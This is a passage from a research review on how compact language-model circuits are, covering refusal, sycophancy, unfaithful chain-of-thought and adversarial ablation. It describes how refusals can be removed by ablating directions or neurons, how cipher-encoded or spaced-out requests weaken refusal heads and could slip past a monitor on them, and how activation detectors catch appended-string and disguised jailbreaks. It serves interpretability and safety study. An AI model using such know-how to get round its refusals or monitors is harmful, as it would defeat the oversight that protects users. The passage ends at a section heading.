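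This test doesn't reveal the backup, B, because A works whatever we do to B. To find B, we have to include A in the random ablation. If we ablate each component with a probability of one half, A matters only when B is off, so its average effect is 0.5. B's average effect is also 0.5 and C's is 0.1, which gives a participation ratio of about 2.4.

Real models have far too many subsets to test them all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore use random samples together with an adversary that looks for the worst case. They break each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents. A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from $g=0$ (irrelevant) to $g=1$ (needed). They then multiply each piece by

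$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le1.$$

A needed piece always keeps its full strength, while an irrelevant piece can have any strength from zero to full, set by $r$. Stochastic ablation picks $r$ at random, whereas in adversarial ablation an optimiser chooses $r$ to change the model's output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance so that the output stays nearly the same despite the ablation.

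Bushnaq and colleagues require this much because they want to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. Without this requirement, someone could invent a separate component for each prompt that reproduces the model's answer to that prompt. Each component would look like a perfect one-component circuit if we ablated all the others, but together they would be a lookup table. If the circuits for two prompts are right, the model should still answer both prompts when the components of both circuits are active.

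Training with random samples alone was not enough, because the adversary could later find combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces that made the output worse than random guessing. With the adversary included in training, the model needed an average of 205 of about 10,000 active pieces at each token. Randomly ablating the rest raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84.

The result can still fail if an adversary chooses which supposedly irrelevant pieces to ablate. After 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. The figure of 205 therefore describes the model reasonably well under random ablation, but some sets of these pieces matter a great deal together.

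Adversarial ablation can make a localised behaviour look diffuse, because components that the model makes no real use of still usually add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 100 of these idle components, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1, so that the noise cancels. Ablating each with a probability of one half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, but an adversary can ablate exactly the fifty negative ones and shift it by 5. We would then have to add idle components to the circuit for it to pass the test.

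To keep the adversary from exploiting noise, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same ablation on every prompt in a batch. The noise differs from prompt to prompt, so an ablation that exploits it on one prompt mostly fails on the others, while a real flaw in the circuit shows up on many prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer to how much robustness a circuit needs, and suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform. For example, an auditor who plans to switch off a whole group of components needs the circuit to hold up under that change.

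### Circuits shared between tasks

A small circuit tells us little about a behaviour if the model needs the same components for everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

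They measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured a specificity gap. This is how many more points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's circuit. They did all of this for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, and again for circuits of MLP neurons:

| Measure and scoring method | Heads and whole MLPs | Neurons |
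|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits were stable across examples, but ablating a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were clearly task-specific, but few of the neurons recurred across examples. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so switching to features doesn't seem to fix this instability.

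The overlap between coarse circuits comes mostly from the MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were whole MLPs and three were attention heads. These components probably do general work that almost any prompt requires. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the start of the text.

If an audit finds that ablating 20 heads and MLPs destroys a model's ability to refuse, that is weak evidence that refusal is localised, because the same components might also be essential for addition. A neuron circuit is more likely to be specific to refusal, but one that explains why the model refused a single request may explain little about why it refuses another.

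Li and Subramani's tasks all have short, checkable answers, and none concerns safety. For their main results, they included the top 10% of components in every circuit regardless of how many the task needs, which may add to the overlap. Still, the contrast between coarse and fine circuits is very large, and it appeared with both scoring methods.

The scoring methods agreed poorly. For the same task, the coarse circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. A difference between two circuits may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the behaviour.

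### Removing a behaviour without harming others

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn specificity into a score. Their removal measure, which they call kill, is the same as necessity ($N$) earlier in this report. They then subtract the damage to other tasks:

$$\text{Net}=\min\{1,\text{Kill}\}-\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}\max\{0,\text{Kill}_j\},$$

where $\mathcal T$ is a set of control tasks. If ablating a circuit removes 90% of the target behaviour and 10%, 30%, 0% and 40% of four other abilities, net is $0.9-0.2=0.7$. A circuit that damages everything equally scores about zero. The formula ignores any improvement on a control task, so it can't make up for damage elsewhere.

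JuntaLearner is a search method for finding circuits that score well. It ablates sets of attention heads together, measures how much of the behaviour is lost, and learns to choose the sets whose removal reduces the behaviour most. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can be in the same set, and shrink during training.

They tested it on five tasks in three models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B, and summarised each measure over many circuit sizes with CRS:

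| Method | Kill | Net | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by absolute effect | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

MAttr's circuits are about as faithful as JuntaLearner's but clearly worse for removing a behaviour. This fits how the methods work, since MAttr learns by ablating everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner by ablating the circuit itself. The best set of components for reproducing a behaviour can differ from the best set for disabling it, so a behaviour may not have a single circuit size.

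The table is much weaker evidence for the search method. Patching single heads did almost as well, even though it misses the interactions that motivate the paper. Choosing settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's net score to 0.54, but the researchers chose those settings using the same score they report. Holding later heads fixed, which worked well in the name-mover example, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The search method's clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head.

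The net measure is useful whichever method finds the circuit, because the removal score alone doesn't count damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from EAP-IG removed the target behaviour about as well as the best methods on four of the five tasks. But their net score was negative on three tasks, which means they did more damage to the other tasks than to the target.

### What a small circuit is worth

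Some critics doubt that researchers should look for the smallest circuit. *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components*, a short forum post, argues that this search produces simple explanations of how the model handles single inputs, whether or not the model's computation is simple. A model might combine hundreds of features to answer one prompt, and a faithful explanation would have to include them.

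The post compares a model to an operating system, which may use thousands of its parts for a single task. People can still understand it because it has a manageable number of different parts and they know what each one does. On this view, researchers should try to limit the number of distinct parts in the whole model and accept that many are active at once.

A layer can perform more computations than it has neurons, but the known ways of doing this work only if few of those computations are in use at a time. This is a good reason to expect some sparsity, but a small fraction of the total can still be a large number. Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model uses 205 pieces per token, which is only 2% of those available but still a lot for a person to follow.

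The best argument for small circuits is that we can run checks on them that would take too many runs on larger ones. Testing every combination of ten heads takes 1,024 runs per prompt. Twenty heads take about a million runs, and forty take about a trillion. Even testing only pairs takes 4,950 experiments for 100 neurons and about 50 million for 10,000.

Small circuits are also easier to understand. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* draws a comparison with a computer function, which is easier to understand with ten inputs than with ten thousand. It also notes that features in ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to depend slightly on a long tail of earlier features, whose small effects can add up to a large one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* uses the size of the pruned circuit as its measure of interpretability.

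Circuit size seems a reasonable measure of interpretability if interpretability means how much work it takes to understand a circuit, but size is not evidence that the circuit is right. The nine-edge circuit for closing a string is valuable because a person can check every edge and test the circuit's predictions. If a circuit with 200 nodes predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts better than one with 12, we should believe the larger one and conclude that the behaviour is less localised than we had hoped.

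### Controls for a fair comparison

If a team reports a circuit of 50 components for one behaviour and 500 for another, we need to rule out several other explanations for the difference before concluding that the first behaviour is more localised. The same applies when comparing circuit sizes in one model before and after training.

The team must use the same granularity, type of ablation and faithfulness threshold for both circuits. The scoring method must also be the same, because EAP-IG and RelP agree so little, and ideally the result should hold with a second method. If the test includes an adversary, the adversary should get the same number of steps on both behaviours.

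Each circuit also needs a comparison with random sets of the same size, because ablating almost anything does some harm. Li and Subramani draw these sets from outside the circuit and match the number of heads and MLPs, since a whole MLP is a much larger part of the model than a single head. They then report

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

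If the full model gets 90% of answers right, ablating a 50-component circuit leaves 20%, and ablating 50 random components leaves 75%, the gap between the two ablations is $55/90\approx0.61$ of the full model's accuracy. If ablating the random components left only 25%, the gap would be 0.06, and the circuit would be hardly more important than any other 50 components.

Repeating a measurement with several random seeds shows how much the numbers vary by chance. *Induction Meets Biology* repeated the whole procedure five times, each time with a new sample of data and a new search for the circuit.

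Finally, the team should test both circuits on prompts it didn't use to find them. More prompts from the same template are a weak test, because a circuit can rely on whatever the template holds constant. The best prompts are ones where two plausible explanations predict different answers. In the weight-sparse replication, for example, sentences with two names of the same gender exposed the wrong circuits.

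## Refusal and sycophancy

Most of the circuits described so far perform simple tasks with short answers that are easy to check. Refusal and sycophancy are harder to measure and matter more for safety. Researchers have found small sets of components that strongly affect both behaviours, but have much less evidence that those components normally produce the behaviours.

### From one refusal direction to several

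An early post about Llama-2-7b-chat, *Refusal mechanisms*, identified six attention heads that push the model towards refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. In the better-known *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and others found one direction in the residual stream of each chat model they studied that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

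This result identifies a direction in the residual stream, but not a circuit. Any layer can write to the direction or read from it, so thousands of components could each contribute a little. The result doesn't show how many components compute the refusal signal or how many respond to it.

Later work also found more than one direction that affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for "cones", sets of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts, where every mixture affects refusal. It found cones with up to five basic directions at right angles to each other in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested.

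*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. The cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4–0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and a few pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, though each also has features that affect the style of the refusal. This fits the earlier finding in *C-ΔΘ* that different categories of refusal use many of the same channels.

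Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracts a direction for each. Steering along either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. The researchers then designed a prompt for which the two directions should have opposite effects, and the results matched this prediction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, this work also showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around its safeguards) has stopped it from refusing.

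*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS, where the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. It also shows why steering experiments need controls. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along the harmfulness direction at first reversed 23% of the model's judgements. When the researchers repeated the test at a matched strength and compared it with a random direction, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed none. They now rely on the result from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where steering along this direction reversed 33%.

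A full circuit for refusal would have to cover both how the model recognises a harmful request and how that recognition leads to a refusal.

### The circuits before and after the refusal direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for circuits on both sides of the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The direction gives one number at each token, called its coordinate, which measures how far the residual stream points that way:

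$$z_v(x,t)=v^\top h_\ell(x,t),$$

where $v$ is the direction (with length 1) and $h_\ell(x,t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of prompt $x$. For refusal, $\ell$ is 15. A reconstruction circuit consists of edges before that layer that can rebuild the coordinate after the researchers have disturbed it. A transmission circuit consists of later edges that carry a change in the coordinate through to the words the model writes. They used EAP-IG to find both.

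To find the reconstruction circuit for refusal, they removed the direction throughout the model and looked for the edges that would restore the coordinate if only those edges kept their normal activations. This gave the 699-edge circuit described at the start of this report, which also had a necessity of 93.9% on 64 new prompts.

They tested the effect on the model's behaviour using a different set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests, but 6.3% after the direction was removed. When only these 3,000 edges had normal activations, it refused 95.3%. When these edges were ablated and everything else was normal, it refused 20.3%.

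The best evidence that these edges act through the refusal direction comes from a restoration test. Its measure is the log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt, which were normally 4.94 (a probability of about 99%). Ablating the 3,000 edges reduced them to −9.73, while ablating three random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then put back only the normal coordinate at layer 15, one number per token, and the log-odds rose to 4.10. The share of the loss recovered was

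$$\frac{4.10-(-9.73)}{4.94-(-9.73)}\approx 94\%.$$

Restoring a single number at each token repairs nearly all the damage that ablating thousands of edges caused on this measure, so most of that damage must have come from losing that number.

The transmission circuit for refusal has 8,000 edges. Steering against refusal cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. The rate was 9.4% when the steering could spread only through this circuit, and stayed at 98.4% when it could spread only through a random circuit of the same size. Blocking the 8,000 edges completely cancelled the effect of steering, but when the random circuit's edges were blocked instead, steering still cut the rate to 7.8%.

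Joining two separately discovered halves gave the two-stage circuit described earlier, which has about half as many edges as the connected circuit from a direct search. A direct search limited to the same 10,699 edges gave a circuit with a faithfulness of 71.1%, compared with 85.6% for the two-stage circuit. The difference was larger when the model wrote full replies. The model refused 90.6% of requests when only the two-stage circuit kept its normal activations, but 51.6% when only the direct-search circuit of the same size did.

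### Why sycophancy looks less compact

To study sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu gave the model pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for normal ones. A language model then scored each response from 0 to 100. They steered the model with two directions, one taken from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations averaged over the response. On 300 new questions, the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the sycophantic and normal instructions, the response direction closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%.

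The main results for the two behaviours were:

| Task of the circuit | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Carry steering to the output | 8,000 edges (4.1% of candidates), $F$ = 87.1% | 2,998 edges (4.3%), $F$ = 91.6% |
| Rebuild the coordinate from the input | 699 edges (0.27%), $F$ = 98.8% | Prompt direction: 16,451 edges (6.3%), $F$ = 101.3%. Response direction: 14,656 edges (3.1%), $F$ = 77.1% |
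| Reproduce the effect of a natural change in the prompt | Not tested | 99,979 edges, $F$ = 76.8% |

The transmission circuits for refusal and sycophancy are about equally compact. The sycophancy circuit has fewer edges, but it starts at layer 20, so there were fewer candidate edges. Steering with the response direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score fell almost as far, to 39.4, when the steering could spread only through the circuit, and barely changed, at 79.7, when it could spread only through a random one.

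The reconstruction circuits are much larger for sycophancy. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges rebuilt both coordinates, but some only joined components next to the target, and the set contained no complete paths from the input. When the researchers required complete paths, the response direction never reached the 85% criterion, even in the largest circuit they tried, which had 14,656 edges.

The last row of the table comes from a more natural experiment. The researchers replaced the sycophantic instruction with the normal one, rather than disturbing a coordinate, and looked for the edges that explained the model's change in preference. Ablating a circuit of 9,776 edges removed the sycophancy (necessity 101.1%), but the circuit alone produced little of it (faithfulness 16.9%). With about ten times as many edges, the circuit alone gave a sycophancy score of 75.1, close to the normal 80.5.

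The response direction therefore accounts for only part of natural sycophancy. To measure how much, the researchers copied parts of the residual stream at layer 20 from the run with the normal instruction into the run with the sycophantic instruction. Replacing only the coordinate along the response direction removed 29.7% of the model's shift in preference towards sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%.

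### Carrying a change and producing a behaviour

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu conclude that a circuit that transmits steering doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour in normal use. Removing the circuit may stop steering from working, but tracing it won't show what triggers the behaviour without steering, and those triggers may act through other circuits as well.

The sycophancy result is similar. Steering works through only 2,998 edges, but the model normally becomes sycophantic through a much broader computation. A developer who monitored only those edges could miss most of what happens when a user's prompt encourages flattery.

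The same caution applies to the 699 edges for refusal. They rebuild a coordinate that the researchers removed, which is not the same as forming it in response to a harmful request. The study did not repeat the natural-instruction experiment for refusal, so it doesn't show whether refusal would also need around 100,000 edges.

Even so, refusal is probably more localised than sycophancy in this model, since its coordinate accounted for 94% of the damage in one test, while sycophancy's accounted for 30% of the natural shift in another. The study covered only one model and did not check whether other abilities depend on the same edges. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the missing check is a serious gap, because the coarse circuits in their study overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks.

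### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found an even smaller number by counting neurons. Their method scores an MLP neuron by how strongly it responds to a small change in the prompt and how directly its output favours one type of opening word over another. For refusal, they measured the difference in average logit between openings such as "Sorry" and openings such as "Sure".

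In Qwen3-4B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons, out of 350,208, reduced this gap by 64% on the 16 prompts that had identified them. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, the gap fell as the researchers ablated more neurons:

| Neurons ablated | Fall in the refusal gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 39.7% |
| 50 | 56.6% |
| 100 | 64.3% |
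| 200 | 71.3% |

The effect levels off below 100%. These neurons are important for the opening word, but the rest of the model still tends to produce a refusal even without 200 of them.

Ablating the 50 neurons changed the type of response in 80% of the model's full replies to 520 harmful prompts. In 57% of cases, the model replaced the standard refusal with a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical. Only three replies gave harmful help, and all three included a disclaimer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses.

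One of their own results fits this poorly. In a smaller test, they counted 12 of 14 prompts as having changed from refusal to compliance after they ablated 50 neurons. They don't explain the difference, but they generated only 60 tokens per reply in that test, so they may have counted a reply without the standard refusal as compliance even if a warning followed. The larger test used a more detailed classification and is better evidence about harm, but the conflict shows how much the conclusion depends on what counts as a refusal.

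The refusal neurons varied by subject. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66% of the top 50 neurons were the same, but the most important neuron from the general search was not in the top 500. Ablating the neurons from the general search made the model refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 suicide prompts.

Results also differed greatly between models. Ablating 50 neurons lowered the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B (on another set of prompts) and by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation had no effect, regardless of the number of neurons. A finding that 50 neurons shape refusals in Qwen3-4B therefore does not apply to chat models in general.

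Liu and colleagues also found very small sets of neurons that affect sycophancy. They asked Qwen3.5-2B factual questions and challenged its correct answers. The model gave in on 36.7% of 30 questions, but on none after they ablated 20 neurons. These neurons also help the model correct its users. Ablating ten of them reduced its rate of correcting false claims from 51.5% to zero on 200 prompts, and doubling their activations instead raised the rate to 88%. The neurons seem to make the model question whatever statement came last, whether the user's or its own.

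One example shows that the neurons affect the opening of an answer more than the knowledge behind it. When the user suggested that London was the capital of France, the model with ten ablated neurons began by agreeing, but then wrote that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France.

These findings are compatible with the much larger sycophancy circuits of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu. Liu and colleagues studied whether a small model agrees with a false statement, judging mostly by the first word of its reply, and looked for neurons near the output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied flattery and excessive agreement across whole replies, and traced them back to the input. A sycophancy circuit can have 20 neurons or 100,000 edges depending on which part of the behaviour researchers measure. Model size may matter too. Qwen3-4B still gave in on 16.7%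 of questions after 50 neurons were ablated, down from 60%.

### Gate and amplifier heads

The neurons in *Perturbation Probing* act late in the model. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked earlier in the model for the attention heads that turn recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal. He tested harmful requests and topics that the Chinese government censors.

Recognising that a prompt is politically sensitive doesn't by itself determine how a model answers. In an earlier study, Frank found that a simple classifier could tell with 94–99% accuracy, from the activations of four models, whether a prompt was politically sensitive. Yet Qwen2.5-7B wrote propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88% of cases.

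In three models, Frank describes a middle-layer head, the gate, that starts the process and several later heads, the amplifiers, that strengthen the signal. The gate in Qwen3-8B ranked only 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct effect on the output, measured on 120 pairs of prompts. It stood out only when Frank swapped the activations of single heads between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one. Ablating each model's gate weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads he tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

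The name "gate" may overstate this head's control. Swapping its activation in Qwen3-8B changed Frank's measure by only about 1% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts in one direction, and 0.3% in the other. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance, because none of 10,000 randomised versions of the test gave an effect as large. But Frank ran the swap on only ten heads, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

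He also checked whether these heads affected real replies. For Phi-4-mini, people who didn't know which heads he had altered labelled 33 replies in each condition:

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

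Refusal in Phi-4-mini is thus fairly compact, since altering ten heads can make a large difference, but no single head or layer controls it. The human-scored test lacks a control with ten random heads, but altering 26 heads had less effect than altering the best ten, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the number of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, altering several groups of heads together reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30 in an automated test.

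Backup components may partly explain why altering single heads has so little effect. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. A count of the features active during a normal refusal would miss these.

Frank screened nine more models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in each. He did not test whether later heads depended on them, so the evidence is weaker than for the first three models. In each of four pairs of models from the same generation, the most influential head had a smaller effect in the larger model. If this pattern holds more widely, refusal may become harder to attribute to single heads as models grow, though other ways of choosing the heads could give a different trend.

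The gate also depends on how a request is written. When Frank encoded requests with a simple cipher, the gate's effect fell by about 99% in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B and by 70% in Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-mini, a related signal appeared in layers after the gate, too late for the gate to use it. A monitor that checked only this head could therefore miss requests that the model decodes in later layers.

### Where in the text refusal forms

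None of these circuits clearly shows at which token the model starts to refuse. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, for example, sum the refusal coordinate over the whole prompt, so an edge can be in their circuit because of its effect at any token.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tested each token position separately in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used two questions that were identical except that one was about making a bomb and the other about making a cake. They copied the residual stream at one token, over three consecutive layers, from the bomb run into the cake run. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, that position contained enough information to cause a refusal.

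The results followed a clear pattern across the text:

- **Before the harmful word,** copying had no effect. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so this is what should happen.
- **At the harmful word,** copying caused refusals even from the earliest layers. This is unsurprising too, since it amounts to replacing "cake" with "bomb".
- **Just after the harmful word,** copying did nothing in early layers but had its strongest effect in the middle layers. By then the model had done something with the word.
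- **Further along,** the effect weakened. It rose again at the last token of the prompt but stayed below its earlier peak.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs of prompts, and the effective layers became deeper as the text continued. The researchers judged success by whether the model wrote a full refusal, which matters because some copies led the model to start with "I'm" and continue with "happy" instead of "sorry".

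In the bomb example, the token just after the harmful word is the question mark, which is also the end of the user's instruction. *Minionese* notes that the work separating harmfulness from refusal read harmfulness from the instruction and refusal from the tokens after it. The peak that Hu and colleagues found might therefore be partly a signal that the request is harmful, which the model turns into a refusal at later tokens. Copying either signal could make the model refuse, so Hu and colleagues' test can't tell them apart.

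The tokens after the instruction include the assistant header, a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) inserted a second header partway through replies and read the model's activations there. Using these activations, a linear classifier could tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families. It did much worse with activations from the last word the model had written. The signal at the header also became clearer as the reply got longer.

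A classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but here there is also behavioural evidence that models do. When the researchers inserted the header partway through a harmful reply, most well-aligned models stopped and refused over 95% of the time, however long the reply already was. Some models, including DeepSeek's, refused less reliably even though the classifier still worked almost perfectly, so the information was evidently present but didn't always lead to a refusal.

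These studies measure different things, so refusal doesn't have to start in only one of these places. Information about harm seems to appear at the harmful word, become a strong cause of refusal within the next few tokens, and be easy to read at the header, so it would be wrong to look for the whole circuit at the last token, as many studies of the refusal direction do.

### What attribution graphs of refusals show

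An attribution graph can show which features connect these tokens on one prompt. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a bomb-making request that spelled out "bomb" as separate letters. They had chosen it as a routine comparison for a successful jailbreak and had expected the model to refuse for the usual reason.

The graph began as expected, with features for the letters activating features for "bomb", which activated features for harmful requests and then for refusing. But in direct requests, the refusal also depended on features for *making* a bomb. This graph had no such features, and the word "make" had very little influence.

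This gave the researchers a prediction they could test without looking inside the model. If "make" didn't matter, Haiku should also refuse when asked how to *detect* a bomb, with spaces between the letters of "bomb". It did refuse, and it wrongly described the question as one about creating explosives. When "bomb" was spelled normally, Haiku answered the same question.

A second graph suggested why the refusal mentioned creating explosives. Haiku had started to refuse, and it combined the idea of a bomb with the need to name something it would refuse to do. When Chen and Lindsey strongly suppressed the refusal features, the model instead wrote "bomb detection", which the user had asked about.

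The graph still didn't show why the spelling triggered the refusal, because the paths into the harmful-request features came mostly from error nodes. Chen and Lindsey suspect that spaced-out letters look like jailbreaks from the model's training, but found no feature that would confirm this.

Some feature labels were also misleading. Several features appeared to be specifically about making bombs because the public collection of example texts was too narrow. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, one of these features was just as active for usernames containing "bomb" and for a bomb emoji. An auditor who trusted the examples would have concluded that the model was responding to a request to make a bomb, an explanation the experiment ruled out.

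A small study of Gemma-2-2b-it, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, also suggests that different prompts lead to refusal by different routes. The researchers wrote three harmless requests and searched layer 5 for the features that would most increase the refusal signal in later layers. For a request about hugging someone, they found features for sexual content and violence. For a request about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, they found a feature for infectious disease, and for one about a payment from a client, they found a feature for scams.

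Activating any of these features made the model refuse, usually with a reason that matched the feature. For example, the "infectious disease" feature made it warn about a dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal. The researchers hand-picked prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and summed the scores across all tokens. The study is therefore good evidence that these routes to refusal exist, but not that they explain most refusals.

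If refusals generally work this way, using more varied prompts to find a refusal circuit will produce a larger circuit. The later steps may be shared across subjects, as the core of common refusal features suggests, while the early steps depend on the subject. A circuit found only with prompts about weapons could look compact and leave out how the model recognises a scam.

### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

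None of these studies used the size or concentration of a circuit to predict whether a model would refuse a new prompt. The closest attempt is a ratio in *Perturbation Probing*, which divides the last layer's MLP contribution towards refusal or compliance by the contribution already in the residual stream entering that layer. Liu and colleagues found that, across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variance in how much ablating the selected neurons reduced the refusal gap.

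This result is useful because computing the ratio takes only one run of the model per prompt. But the ratio predicts the outcome of an ablation experiment, not the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers also chose their cutoffs after seeing the results. Individual models can be far from the trend. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B have ratios of 0.62 and 0.20, yet ablation reduced the gap by 39% in both.

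Detectors based on activations can identify harmful requests in new prompts. Hu and colleagues trained one to recognise the pattern that a harmful request leaves across tokens and layers. They excluded the main types of jailbreak from its training data, but it still caught over 85% of attacks that add a string of text after the request and over 97% of attacks that disguise the request in a longer story or instruction. At the same setting, it also flagged 10% of test prompts that were harmless but designed to look suspicious.

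A method that reads the activations at the harmful word should still work when text is added at the end of the request. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so the added text can't change those activations. This argument doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request itself, and encoded requests remain a difficult case.

The detector and the linear classifier of Zhang and colleagues both depend on where the signal is, not on how few components produce it. Chen and Lindsey's successful prediction about "detect" also came from a graph's content, not its size. For now, measures of sparsity are more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting what a model will do.

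### Deception and unfaithful reasoning

There is even less comparable work on deception. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite a 2026 workshop paper by Manav Pandey on a circuit that sycophancy shares with lying. A shared circuit would fit cases in which a model agrees with a false statement while representing the right answer, much like the London example. But the circuit a model uses when told to lie may not be the one it would use to deceive people for its own purposes.

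The nearest attempt to turn circuits into a safety test concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes before its answer. These steps are unfaithful if they don't reflect how the model actually reached the answer. (This is a different use of the word from the faithfulness of a circuit.) Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for a mismatch between the two:

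1. In each sentence of the reasoning, they select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. They trace an attribution graph for those tokens, and a neural network compresses each graph into a vector.
3. They make a second vector for each sentence from the model's average activations while it processed that sentence.
4. They link the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of vector, and measure how different the two graphs are. A larger difference counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

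Shen and colleagues report that this detector beat earlier ones on four datasets of reasoning labelled for faithfulness. The score measures disagreement between two graphs, so it doesn't show whether unfaithful reasoning uses a smaller or larger circuit. Both graphs come from the model's activations, including the one that represents the written text. Because trained networks produce the vectors, the detector could be responding to something else that tends to accompany unfaithful reasoning in those datasets. To show that it detects the mismatch itself, researchers would need to change the computation behind an answer while keeping the written reasoning the same, and check that the score rises.

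## When training changes behaviour

Developers often have versions of a model from before and after a round of training, and find that the newer one does something the older one didn't. If a few components account for the difference, developers could inspect them, and perhaps undo that part of the training without repeating the rest. Tracing the behaviour's circuit in the newer model isn't enough to find these components, because the circuit includes everything the behaviour depends on, and training may have left most of that unchanged.

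### Restoring and grafting

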